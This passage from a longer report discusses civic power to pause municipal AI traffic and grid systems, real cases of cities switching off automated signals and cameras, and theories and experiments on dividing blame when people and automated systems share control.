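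A precedence rule could fill this gap. For example, the control room could suspend a hold for up to four hours when there is immediate danger, as long as it logged its reasons and told the board at once. After that, only the board could extend the suspension. The four-hour limit would copy the one Mushkani gives engineers for stopping the software.

Electricity adds a further difficulty, because a utility may refuse a grid operator's instruction only on a few listed grounds. The utility can follow both the operator and the board if the board's fallback changes only which circuits lose power, but not if the exempt circuits leave too little to cut. The proposal does not specify whom the utility should obey in that case.

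Mushkani mentions "strategic overrides" only as something real deployments would have to guard against. A neighbourhood that wanted less through traffic could keep requesting pauses, since the proposal sets no limit on renewing a 30-day hold. Operators could also exploit the thresholds by tuning a controller to keep the ratio at 1.19. A waiting period between holds would help with repeated requests, and publishing the ratio itself, not just whether it had crossed the limit, would help with the tuning.

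The proposal does not cover liability either. If a driver hits a pedestrian while the signals are on the fixed plan, the vendor can say its software was not in control, the operator can say the board ordered the fallback, and the board can say engineers had approved it. In the load-shedding simulation, other customers lose an extra 35.5 MWh because of the switch, and a customer in that position might well sue.

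The proposal does better on accountability, because notices, logs and reports would give outsiders material to question. However, the board would conduct the periodic reviews of its own power. A separate body, such as the city council, would have to act as the board's forum in Bovens's sense.

### Pauses that cities have ordered

The closest real case to a municipal pause went in the opposite direction from Mushkani's simulation. In Hamm, Germany, an AI traffic-light system that used cameras to detect cyclists and pedestrians early and give them green first caused long queues of cars in the evening. After drivers complained, the city decided to switch the AI off from 3:30 to 5:30 pm and use a conventional plan, according to heise's *AI traffic lights in Hamm to work without AI in the afternoon*. Nearby construction may have contributed to the queues, and the city planned new tests before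 restoring the AI. Drivers are residents too, so a power to pause will not always help the people Mushkani wants to protect.

In Essenbach, Bavaria, the central operator did object when the mayor took up drivers' complaints that a new "AI" signal kept side streets on red while the main road was empty. The state's traffic management office replied that the signal was working as intended, because its main purpose was safety, not traffic flow. heise's *AI traffic lights in Essenbach annoy drivers* also reports that, according to the office, full AI control had no legal basis yet, so the signal ran on camera detection and preset programs. Mushkani's proposal would not clearly help the town, since it covers municipal and contracted systems and the signal belongs to a state project.

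Seattle changed its system without pausing it. In 2017 the city's transport department, SDOT, installed SCOOT, an older kind of adaptive signal control, along Mercer Street. SDOT's *Adapting to Mercer Street* (2017) defended the decision not to show a walk signal in every cycle, arguing that it would be inefficient when no pedestrians were present. Mushkani's fallback would show one in every cycle. Pedestrians then noticed that they had less time to start crossing, and within about two months staff had added 8 to 33 seconds at six junctions, according to SDOT's *More Time to Walk along Mercer* (2017). Adjusting the settings kept at least some of the faster journeys the system had brought, which a switch to a fixed plan might have lost.

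Residents' complaints in Seattle revealed a harm that measuring vehicle speed would have missed. SDOT's *University District Transportation Technology & Safety Improvements* lists travel time and reliability results for a later trial of adaptive control at six other signals. Mushkani's monitors would add pedestrian waiting times to such an evaluation, which would be useful even if nobody ever ordered a pause.

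#### Orders that did not switch the system off

Surveillance cameras are a different kind of system, but they show that a city can have the authority to stop a device without the technical means. In September 2020 San Diego's mayor ordered staff to cut off access to the cameras on its "smart" streetlights. The cameras shared a power supply with the lamps, so cutting the power would have left hundreds of streetlights dark. The vendor, Ubicquia, disabled access but told officials it had not designed the units with a software off switch, according to Voice of San Diego. The cameras kept storing footage, for five days at a time, and Ubicquia declined to stop this until the city paid for the previous year's service.

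The shutdown also lasted far longer than 30 days. Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023) reports that the council approved police use of cameras and number-plate readers on 500 streetlights almost three years later. A time limit like Mushkani's would have forced an earlier decision, though perhaps before the city had agreed on rules for using the cameras.

Two other American cities had similar trouble with Flock Safety, which supplies number-plate cameras. Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered 16 cameras off, and weeks later the company's technicians installed two more. In Eugene, Oregon, at least one of 57 cameras was still active weeks after officials ordered them all off. A resident who campaigned against the cameras said the city had no way to control when they were on, according to The Record's *Flock cameras remained active in two cities*. Officials in Evanston, Illinois,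 eventually put plastic bags over theirs. Dayton, Ohio, covered 72 already inactive cameras to reassure residents, Fortune (2026) reports.

A right to pause therefore has to be written into the purchase contract and built into the equipment before anyone needs it. For a similar reason, *The urban right to AI* (2026) treats procurement as one of a city's main means of control over AI. A contract could require an off switch that the city controls, a fallback that works without the vendor's help, and regular tests of both.

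### Should a civic board hold this power?

The case for a civic board is strongest where the operator's targets cause the harm. If managers judge a traffic control room by vehicle delay, its staff have little reason to look for long pedestrian waits, and an official who answers to the same mayor may be slow to intervene. People who use the crossing every day can notice the problem without understanding the software.

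Like the police officer at the junction, a board would see only part of the system. Its members might also represent the residents with the most time to attend meetings. Both problems are less serious when the harm is slow and persistent, because the board has time to hear from the operator and other neighbourhoods. An emergency leaves less time for this, so the engineer's four-hour stop seems a better tool there.

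Mushkani's later paper, *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), gives residents a weaker role. Standing "deliberative cells" of participants can recommend a pause, while a council committee authorises changes in how the city uses a system. The paper concerns software that scores streets or generates planning images, so he may not have abandoned the stronger power for grids and signals. But a city can suspend a scoring tool with much less risk than a signal network, so it is easier to let residents decide directly there. Mushkani acknowledges that interest groups could capture such arrangements, and leaves open whether anyone would use the powers to pause.

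## Theories of responsibility when several parties share control

Political theorists, philosophers and social scientists disagree about who should be held responsible when several people contribute to a bad result. A hypothetical case helps show where they differ.

### A flood, an override and a late ambulance

Suppose a city runs its traffic lights with a vendor's model that keeps learning from recent traffic. One evening a river floods an underpass.

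- At 6:00 pm water starts to fill the underpass. The model keeps sending cars towards it, because its sensors count vehicles and cannot detect water.
- At 6:10 a signal engineer at the junction overrides the model and diverts traffic over a nearby bridge. The vendor's display shows the bridge as clear, but its data are 12 minutes old and nothing on the screen indicates this.
- The control room receives an automatic notice of the override. Its procedure is to adjust the two junctions beyond the bridge, and staff can see the queue there on camera, but they are busy with other floods and leave the junctions as they are.
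- At 6:25 an ambulance gets stuck in the queue. It reaches its patient 9 minutes late, and he suffers lasting harm.

Investigators later estimate that the delay would have been about 2 minutes if the control room had adjusted the junctions. It would also have been about 2 minutes if the display had been current, because the engineer would have picked another route. If she had not overridden the model, cars would have driven into the water.

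### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and Bovens later took it up. Thompson rejected the two usual responses, which hold either the person at the top or the whole group responsible, and defended personal responsibility instead.

His later paper, *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), holds people responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Thompson thinks this test identifies more people than critics expect, provided that investigators describe the outcome narrowly. They cannot trace "the harm done by the flood" to one person, but they can trace "the failure to adjust two junctions" to the shift supervisor. Ignorance also excuses less than officials tend to claim. They can be responsible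 for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake, if competent people in their position would have expected mistakes of that kind.

On this test, the supervisor is responsible for failing to act, since the control room had the notice and the camera picture. Someone at the vendor is responsible for a display that did not show how old its data were, because delayed data are a common fault. The engineer helped cause the queue, but her ignorance excuses her unless she had been trained to check the age of the data. If the control room had two people on duty for work that needed five, some of the responsibility moves to whoever set the staffing.

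Thompson concedes that the individual faults may still add up to less than the harm. Forgetting two junctions on a bad night is a modest fault, but the patient's injury is permanent. He therefore shifts attention from past outcomes to the design of organisations. He proposes that investigators separate personal errors from structural defects, and that the organisation then assign named people to watch for those defects and correct them, so that it is clear whom to blame if these overseers fail.

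Thompson supports this with American inquiries. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to name individuals and instead cited a "failure of imagination", which he thinks left its recommendations only loosely connected to its analysis. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, investigators found that one agency had both promoted drilling and regulated it. Thompson would separate such tasks. He also suggests rules for which body takes priority when several oversee the same activity and come into conflict.

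In the flooded city, a named official could be responsible for ensuring that an override at one junction leads to changes at the next. This would help future patients more than the present one. The official would need access to the vendor's software, which the city would have to secure by contract or law.

### Harm that nobody could foresee

Thompson's test assumes that somebody knew enough, or should have. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this assumption fails for machines that learn.

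Responsibility for an ordinary machine depends on who controls it. The operator is responsible while the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Occasionally nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle down a hole in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society treats the loss as nobody's fault and shares the cost.

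Matthias imagines a lift system that learns from the traffic in a tall building and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Systems that learn by trial and error have to make errors, so the manufacturer cannot remove every error in advance. He concludes that no one can justly be blamed for some of what these machines do, because fair blame requires knowledge and control. He doubts that society will give up such machines, and lists traffic control among the tasks that simpler programs cannot handle.

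In the flood, only the model's preference for the underpass could fall into this gap. The display had an ordinary defect, for which Matthias's traditional rule makes the vendor responsible, and the control room's inaction was a human omission. Even the model's preference is a doubtful case, because the vendor and the city both knew, or could have known, that the model could not detect water. Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warning of its dangers.

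His argument would apply better if the model had learned something nobody anticipated, such as holding ambulances back because traffic flowed more smoothly afterwards. Few of the real failures were of this kind. In San Francisco, for instance, Waymo's staff had chosen the confirmation checks that created the backlog.

### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only part of a wider problem. Bureaucracies and companies produced responsibility gaps long before machines could learn, and AI makes them more complex and opaque. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps, each of which could appear in the flood.

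| Gap | What is missing | How it could appear in the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom others can fairly blame | Each person has a good excuse for a small mistake |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | The engineer cannot tell the control room why the model favoured the underpass |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to citizens | The city cannot tell the patient how the display handles old data |
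| Active responsibility | People who are aware of a duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | The vendor's designers regard flooding as the city's concern |

The first three concern what has already happened, and the last concerns what might happen. Separating them is useful because they need different remedies. Better logs might give the patient an explanation but would not make a designer think about floods. A fine might motivate the vendor without helping the engineer understand the model. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise what they call "solutionism", the hope that a new technical tool or liability rule will close every gap by itself.

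The classification doesn't determine how much responsibility each party should bear, but it does show that closing one gap can leave another open. If the supervisor admits that he forgot the junctions, someone is now culpable, but the city still cannot explain the model's behaviour to the patient.

### Do the gaps matter?

The book chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

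In 2016, Simpson and Müller developed a more detailed version of the second claim, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that no one is to blame. Simpson and Müller would treat AI the same way if it reduces the total risk and keeps the risk to each person as low as possible, and if its makers meet a limit on failures that is as strict as is technically feasible. Any accident that still happened would then be nobody's fault and would involve no injustice.

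A traffic model that shortened the average ambulance journey by always delaying ambulances bound for one district would fail the condition about each person.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object that Simpson and Müller take for granted what reasonable care means for AI, which is still in dispute. Engineers have had a long time to agree on standards for bridges. A learning system's behaviour, by contrast, can be hard to foresee, and it depends on manufacturers, programmers and users together, so nobody has the exclusive control that the older legal standards presuppose.

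The flood partly supports both sides. A display that shows the age of its data is inexpensive and doesn't depend on the poorly understood parts of machine learning, so the vendor can't blame bad luck. But if the city had met every sensible standard and the ambulance had still been 2 minutes late, it would be odd to insist that somebody must be guilty.

### Responsibility along a chain of suppliers

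"The vendor" may be several companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a car whose automated driving system combines one firm's vehicle, another's digital systems, a third's machine learning and data from many other drivers. Several public agencies set rules for it. Each contributor that adds or alters data makes it harder for a citizen to find out who introduced an error.

Suppose the traffic display depends on four suppliers, one each for the road sensors, the mobile network, the database and the screen. Each contract permits a delay of up to 3 minutes. If every supplier takes the full 3 minutes, the engineer sees data that are 12 minutes old, even though every supplier has kept its contract. Under Thompson's test, the responsible party would probably be whoever combined the parts without setting a limit on the total delay. That may be the vendor or the city's own purchasing department.

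Outsourcing causes a second difficulty. Public officials used to decide individual cases, and citizens could question them. When software makes these decisions, much of the officials' discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, often in private firms that are not accountable to voters. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of American welfare systems, in which private contractors could not or would not explain their software's mistakes.

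Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, lists the excuses available in such a chain. Designers can say that they built only an early framework, quality staff that the product met its requirements, managers that they relied on experts, and operators that the system acted by itself. Many of these replies may be true, so an investigator cannot settle who is responsible by finding out who is lying.

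A contract can fix part of this by naming one party to answer for the age of the data on the screen, whichever link caused the delay. That party could then recover its costs from the others. The patient would have one organisation to question instead of four, but only if the city had written such a contract.

### The nearest human

The people at the end of the chain cannot pass responsibility on so easily. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

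Her first case is Three Mile Island, a nuclear accident that Perrow also used as an example. Control-room staff shut off backup pumps that had started automatically, because they thought the system had too much water, when a jammed valve was actually letting it drain away. No instrument showed the water level directly, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filter whose blockage started the accident, and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves.

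Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. The presidential commission recognised systemic problems but wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. Two decades later, a journalist said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened.

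Elish's second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), a first-person account of the research, treats it as the clearest example. On this type of Airbus, pilots give commands to a computer, which moves the aircraft's controls. Commentators found the crash especially tragic because the crew could easily have corrected the fatal error. In Elish's view, they overlooked how the automation had shaped what the pilots could do.

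She accepts that the staff at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but argues that a narrow focus on them hides the role of the designers, managers and regulators who set the conditions. In the flood case, she would expect the press and perhaps the city to concentrate on the engineer, whose override has a name and time attached. The vendor may have decided years earlier, in a meeting, to leave out a timestamp.

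Elish's crumple zone idea works well as a warning but doesn't settle who deserves blame. She studies who gets blamed, which MIT Technology Review notes is a different question from who ought to be. She doesn't specify how much control a person must have before blame is fair. A careless engineer could also call herself a crumple zone, and investigators would need something like Thompson's test to find out whether she was right.

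### Blamed for acting and for not acting

At Three Mile Island, critics blamed the operators for overriding an automatic system. Elish's article opens with a driver who did not override one in time. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver was supposed to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, the driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter.

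The signal engineer could be blamed whether or not she overrode the model. She did override it, and an ambulance was late. If she had left it running and a family had drowned in the underpass, people would have asked why an engineer standing beside the water did nothing. In both cases the result depended on the whole network, but she had authority over only one junction.

This mismatch can distort her decision. Suppose an override carries a 2% chance of serious harm and leaving the model alone carries a 10% chance, so she should override. But suppose people always blame her for harm that follows an override, and for only one in ten harms that follow when she leaves the model alone. Her risk of blame is then 2% if she overrides and 1% if she doesn't. Leaving the model alone is safer for her career, even though it makes serious harm five times as likely.

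A city can reduce this effect by judging her on what she knew and could do at 6:10, whatever happened afterwards. That requires a short written reason, as in Great Britain's control room. Longo recommends audit systems that record the reasons available to operators as well as the outcomes. A note such as "water in underpass, bridge shown clear" would protect her better than trying to recall the evening for an inquiry months later. It would also rightly expose her if she had overridden the model for no good reason.

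### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for "meaningful human control", which does not require a person to approve every action. Longo explains that it has two conditions.

**Tracking** means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people responsible for it. The traffic model did not respond to the relevant facts because it couldn't detect water. It would also fail to respond to those people's moral reasons if it gave an ambulance no more weight than any other vehicle.

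**Tracing** requires that at least one person or institution among those who design or use the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have and their own part in producing them. Longo adds that they should accept that others can hold them to account. Someone at the vendor may have known that the data could be 12 minutes old, while the engineer knew that people would rely on the display in a flood, but tracing failed if nobody knew both.

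Giving a person an override button is therefore not enough for meaningful control. The engineer had the button, but the display did not track the state of the bridge. On this view, those who designed, bought and approved the arrangement bear the main responsibility, because they could have noticed that the conditions for meaningful control were not met. The supervisor still answers for his omission, since he understood his task and had the information.

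The approach is less helpful when the people responsible have conflicting reasons. The engineer wants to keep cars out of the water, and control room staff may want to keep the bridge free for ambulances. If these reasons require opposite signals, the system can track only one of them, and neither condition determines which one it should track, so the city would have to decide that in advance.

Longo also reports an objection from the philosopher Maureen Sie's work that theories tying responsibility to control tend to be built around a person who always understands the situation and can step in deliberately. Few people manage this under pressure. Sie starts instead with how people take part competently in a shared practice, as road users do. They need to recognise the relevant reasons, respond as their role requires, and receive praise or correction over time.

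Sie also separates three kinds of failure that investigators often treat as one. If the supervisor was overloaded, the city needs more staff. If a vendor knew about the old data and concealed it, the vendor broke a norm and deserves blame. If the engineer and the control room reasonably disagreed about how to use the bridge, the city needs a better rule and has no reason to punish anyone.

### Matching responsibility to authority

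Longo applies these theories to disaster response, in particular to teams of human operators and drone swarms. His report is a critical review of the literature and tests no system. Its most practical suggestion is a table that assigns duties to each role, following the principle from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues that responsibility should match a person's actual ability and authority. Applied to the flood, it might look like this:

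| Party | What they could know | What they could change | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal engineer | Water in the underpass | One junction | Whether the diversion was reasonable on the information she had |
| Control-room supervisor | The override and the queue at the bridge | The neighbouring junctions | Leaving them unadjusted |
| City managers | That floods put heavy demands on staff | Staffing, procedures and contracts | Too few people and no limit on the age of data |
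| Vendor | That the display could lag | The display | Hiding the lag |

The engineer's row is short because she had little authority. Drawing up the table before a flood also has an advantage over a later inquiry because it can reveal an unassigned duty. Here, nobody had the task of telling the ambulance service about the diversion.

Such a table can still mislead if it assigns people duties they lack the means to carry out. Longo warns that organisations may turn a principle such as human control into checklists and prompts that demonstrate control without supporting anyone's judgement. A supervisor who has to click "override reviewed" forty times an hour is formally responsible but has little chance to exercise judgement.

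Sharma and Pursiainen recommend supervising transport AI from a distance in routine operation. In emergencies, they would require either human approval or what they call human-in-command, in which people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and the AI works only within them. If the city had set a rule that the model must stop using any underpass during a flood warning, the engineer might not have needed to override it. The people who set the limits would then be accountable for them, and would have had time to think them through.

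Requiring approval in an emergency could create a backlog like the one in San Francisco. Limits set in advance avoid such a backlog, but they cover only emergencies that someone anticipated.

### Paying without finding a culprit

Some lawyers and philosophers would spend less effort on finding the individual responsible. Under strict liability, as in the EU's new product liability rules, the patient would not have to prove that the vendor was careless. It could still be hard to prove that the display caused his injury, since the control room contributed too.

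Collective responsibility assigns responsibility to an organisation as a whole. Thompson reports that its defenders say it avoids unfairly blaming individuals and targets the party best able to pay compensation and make reforms. In the flood, the city could compensate the patient without first deciding whether the engineer, the supervisor or a manager was most at fault. Matthias remarks that society shares the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance, which suggests a still broader version in which a public fund pays the compensation.

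These arrangements serve the patient well, because he needs money soon and it doesn't matter to him which staff were on duty. But they do less to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that legal reforms of this kind can neglect moral responsibility, or fail to explain how people's practices should change along with the rules. Thompson objects that if only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. They still bear many of the consequences, since staff may lose their jobs and residents their services if the city is fined.

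He accepts financial penalties for organisations but does not think they are enough. That position seems right for infrastructure. The city or the vendor can pay the patient promptly under a no-fault rule, while a separate inquiry establishes who did what and assigns someone to correct the problem. This separation should also help people be more truthful in the inquiry, because the engineer can admit that she never checked the age of the data without putting the patient's compensation at risk.

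## Dividing blame: a formal measure and what experiments find

An inquiry into the flooded underpass would have to decide how much the engineer, the control room and the vendor each contributed to the ambulance's delay. Computer scientists have proposed ways to calculate this, and psychologists have measured how ordinary people judge similar cases, but the calculations often differ from people's judgements.

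### When one party's act decides the outcome

Under the usual test of causation, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test fails when more acts contributed to a result than were needed to produce it. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, no single voter changed the outcome, so on this test nobody caused it.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure responsibility by imagining changes to what other people did. A voter, for example, counts as a cause of the result if changing some of the other votes could make that voter's own choice decisive. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed. Anyone who is not a cause has degree 0.

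In the 11 to 0 vote, five other people must switch sides before one voter becomes decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6 to 5 vote, each majority voter is already decisive and has degree 1.

The same calculation works for overrides. Suppose a traffic model is sending cars into deep water, and the engineer, the control room and the vendor's support desk all fail to stop it.

| Rule for stopping the model | k | Degree of each party | Sum |
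|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of them can stop it | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Two must agree | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| All three must agree | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |

The degrees need not add up to one, so they are not shares of damages. If any one of three parties could have stopped a harm that cost €90,000, each has a degree of one, and treating the degrees as shares would bill them €270,000 in total. A high degree also doesn't mean that the arrangement was bad. Letting any one party stop the model is the safest of these rules, because harm then occurs only if all three fail to stop it.

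The measure also does not account for what else a party could have done. In the flood, the engineer, the control room and the vendor each have degree 1 for the ambulance's 9-minute delay, because a change by any of them would have greatly shortened it. But the engineer's alternative was to let cars drive into the water. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, which both seem necessary for a moral judgement.

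In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that accounts for what is normal. This definition might distinguish the control room, which departed from its procedure, from the engineer, who did her job.

### Blame depends on beliefs

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility. The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility across all the situations a party thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely the party thought each one was:

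blame = Σ (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10.

Suppose the signal engineer thought there was a 5% chance that her diversion would delay an ambulance. Her responsibility would be 1 if it did and 0 if it did not, so her blame is 0.05. If a careful engineer would have checked the age of the data and put the chance at 40%, the signal engineer's blame by that standard is 0.4.

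The formula cannot determine which beliefs a court should use to calculate blame. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who does not know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 based on the doctor's actual beliefs, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known. A court could also use beliefs held after the event, which would tend to raise the figure because the harm makes the danger look more likely. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have treated each of these sets of beliefs as relevant.

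### Dividing blame over a series of decisions

Overseeing a traffic model involves many decisions, each of which affects the next. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study teams in this position. They calculate how far a team's expected performance falls short of the best possible, then compare ways of dividing the shortfall. They prove that no method can meet all four of these conditions:

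- **Efficiency:** the blame adds up to the whole shortfall.
- **Symmetry:** parties that contribute equally to the shortfall get equal blame.
- **Invariance:** a party that contributes nothing gets no blame.
- **Performance monotonicity:** a party never gets more blame for behaving in a way that improves the result, if everyone else behaves as before.

An invented example shows how the conditions conflict. A faulty controller runs the signals, and an overseer can override it, though each override slightly lowers the score. The best possible pair of controller and overseer would score 100. With the faulty controller, an overseer who rarely intervenes scores 60 and one who often intervenes scores 70, the most any overseer could score with it. If each overseer instead had the controller that suited them best, the one who rarely intervenes would score 100 and the one who often intervenes would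 score 80, because many of the second overseer's overrides would be unnecessary.

| Method | Rare overrides: overseer + controller | Frequent overrides: overseer + controller |
|---|---|---|
| Actual shortfall | 40 | 30 |
| Shapley value | 5 + 35 = 40 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| Marginal contribution | 10 + 40 = 50 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Average participation | 10 + 20 = 30 | 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 |

The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, measures each party's blame by averaging how much that party would add to the score by improving, over every order in which the parties could improve. An overseer who intervenes often would add nothing by improving first, but would add 20 by intervening less after the controller has improved, so the overseer's blame is 10. For an overseer who rarely intervenes, it is 5. Intervening more often raised the score from 60 to 70 and doubled the overseer's blame.

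Marginal contribution measures only how much each party could improve the result while the other stays the same. It rewards the better overseer, but when overrides are rare it assigns 50 points of blame for a shortfall of 40. It can also assign too little blame. In one test by Triantafyllou and colleagues, the result could improve only if at least two of the four agents changed together, and this method assigned no blame to any of them. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give each agent a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

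Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation as a compromise. It never assigns more blame than the shortfall, and it meets a weaker form of performance monotonicity, but it leaves some of the shortfall unassigned. They tested the methods in a simulated grid where one agent steered and another could override it for a penalty. Average participation and marginal contribution assigned the overriding agent the least blame when it acted on correct beliefs about its partner, but the Shapley value did not.

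For overrides, efficiency seems the best condition to give up. Blaming an overseer for adapting to a faulty machine would discourage useful interventions, while leaving some blame unassigned mainly makes the explanation less complete.

Triantafyllou and colleagues add a rule they call Blackstone consistency, which says that a party should not get more blame just because investigators do not fully know how the parties behave. This protects an engineer whose reasons nobody recorded, but it could also benefit a vendor that lost its logs. A regulator who adopted the rule would need a separate penalty for missing records.

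These methods assume that everyone shares one measure of success, but a town and a grid operator that disagree about whose power to cut do not. They also assess average performance, while a court usually has to judge a single incident. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends the approach to specific events within a series of decisions.

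### Whom people blame when control is shared

The largest set of experiments on shared control comes from Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020). Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. One driver, human or machine, controlled the car while a second monitored and could override. In some stories the second driver overrode a correct decision, and in others the second driver failed to correct the first driver's mistake.

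The first of the five studies had 786 participants in the United States, recruited online. They rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death, and the researchers pooled the two ratings. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the paper, give the averages:

| Arrangement | What went wrong | Human | Machine |
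|---|---|---|---|
| Machine drives, human monitors | Human wrongly overrides | 87 | 16 |
| | Machine errs, human does not override | 73 | 57 |
| Human drives, machine monitors | Machine wrongly overrides | 19 | 84 |
| | Human errs, machine does not override | 78 | 53 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver heavily, whether human or machine. When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. The difference arose because participants were lenient towards the machine, which received a blame score of about 68 in either role when the other driver was also a machine. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, both drivers would have a degree of responsibility of 1 in these cases, because either could have prevented the death.

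The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. It was about 17 points in each of the first two studies and 11 in a study of 375 people who read realistic newspaper articles. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who also read articles, it was only 2.6 points. The last figure is probably the best guide to the general public, which seems to have a slight tendency to excuse machines.

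People do not generally excuse machines. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers when each drove alone. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants rated an AI system's ability to foresee a harmful outcome at 68 points and its human user's at 38. The presence of a human who might have intervened seems to affect blame more than people's general view of machines does.

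#### The effect of an override button

*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants held a person more responsible for an AI system's mistake if the person could in theory have switched to manual control, even when they had no time or ability to do so. ACSH's *The Illusion of Control* reports that in one of the studies, 454 Americans read about an automated car that injured a child, and some versions of the car had an override. People still preferred machines with a manual mode, even when that mode cost more and the AI was more efficient.

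Giving someone an override button can therefore be enough to create a moral crumple zone. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, likewise describe people blaming drivers for crashes the drivers could not reasonably avoid.

Explanations may shift blame too. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) asked people to sort edible mushrooms from poisonous ones with an AI app, then to judge a fictional poisoning that followed a wrong recommendation. Participants blamed the AI less if the app had included explanations. In a follow-up study, blame depended on whether each party seemed obliged and able to prevent the harm. A vendor that adds explanations to a control-room tool may therefore escape some blame for the tool's errors, even if operators are too busy to read them.

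### Overriding compared with not overriding

In Awad and colleagues' first study, a human who wrongly overrode the machine scored 87, and one who failed to correct its mistake scored 73. The machine was also at fault in the second case, which complicates the comparison. The scores were similar when both drivers were human, at 84 and 74, so the gap may have little to do with machines.

The earlier calculation of the signal engineer's incentives assumed that people would blame her for only one in ten of the harms if she left the model alone, which made inaction safer for her career. If these blame scores are a fair guide, her expected blame is 0.02 × 87 = 1.7 for overriding and 0.10 × 73 = 7.3 for leaving the model alone, so overriding is better for her as well as for the public. But participants knew that the human could have saved the pedestrian, whereas after a real failure the public may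 never learn that an engineer could have stepped in.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia and colleagues gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which a doctor received AI advice and a patient came to harm. The advice was for either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor either accepted or rejected it. Participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting unusual advice did not similarly reduce judgments of liability, even though the doctor then gave standard care.

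An engineer who overrides software to follow normal procedure might therefore get less credit than she expects. Doctors are an imperfect model for her, though, because a doctor treats one patient at a time, while her decision affects everyone on the road.

Other findings suggest that the result depends on the task. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarises a military example in which a pilot could launch a strike that endangered a child or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. People held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice.

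*Artificial intelligence in medicine and the negative outcome penalty paradox* argues that after a bad outcome, juries may penalise doctors both for overruling the AI and for accepting its advice. The experiments make this plausible, since participants substantially blamed both people who overrode a machine and people who did not.

Following an AI system may also shift slightly less blame away from a person than following a human would. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants shifted more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one when someone followed selfish advice. The difference was about 2 points, and participants did not punish the person less for following a human than for following an AI.

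### Fire service staff on driverless ambulances

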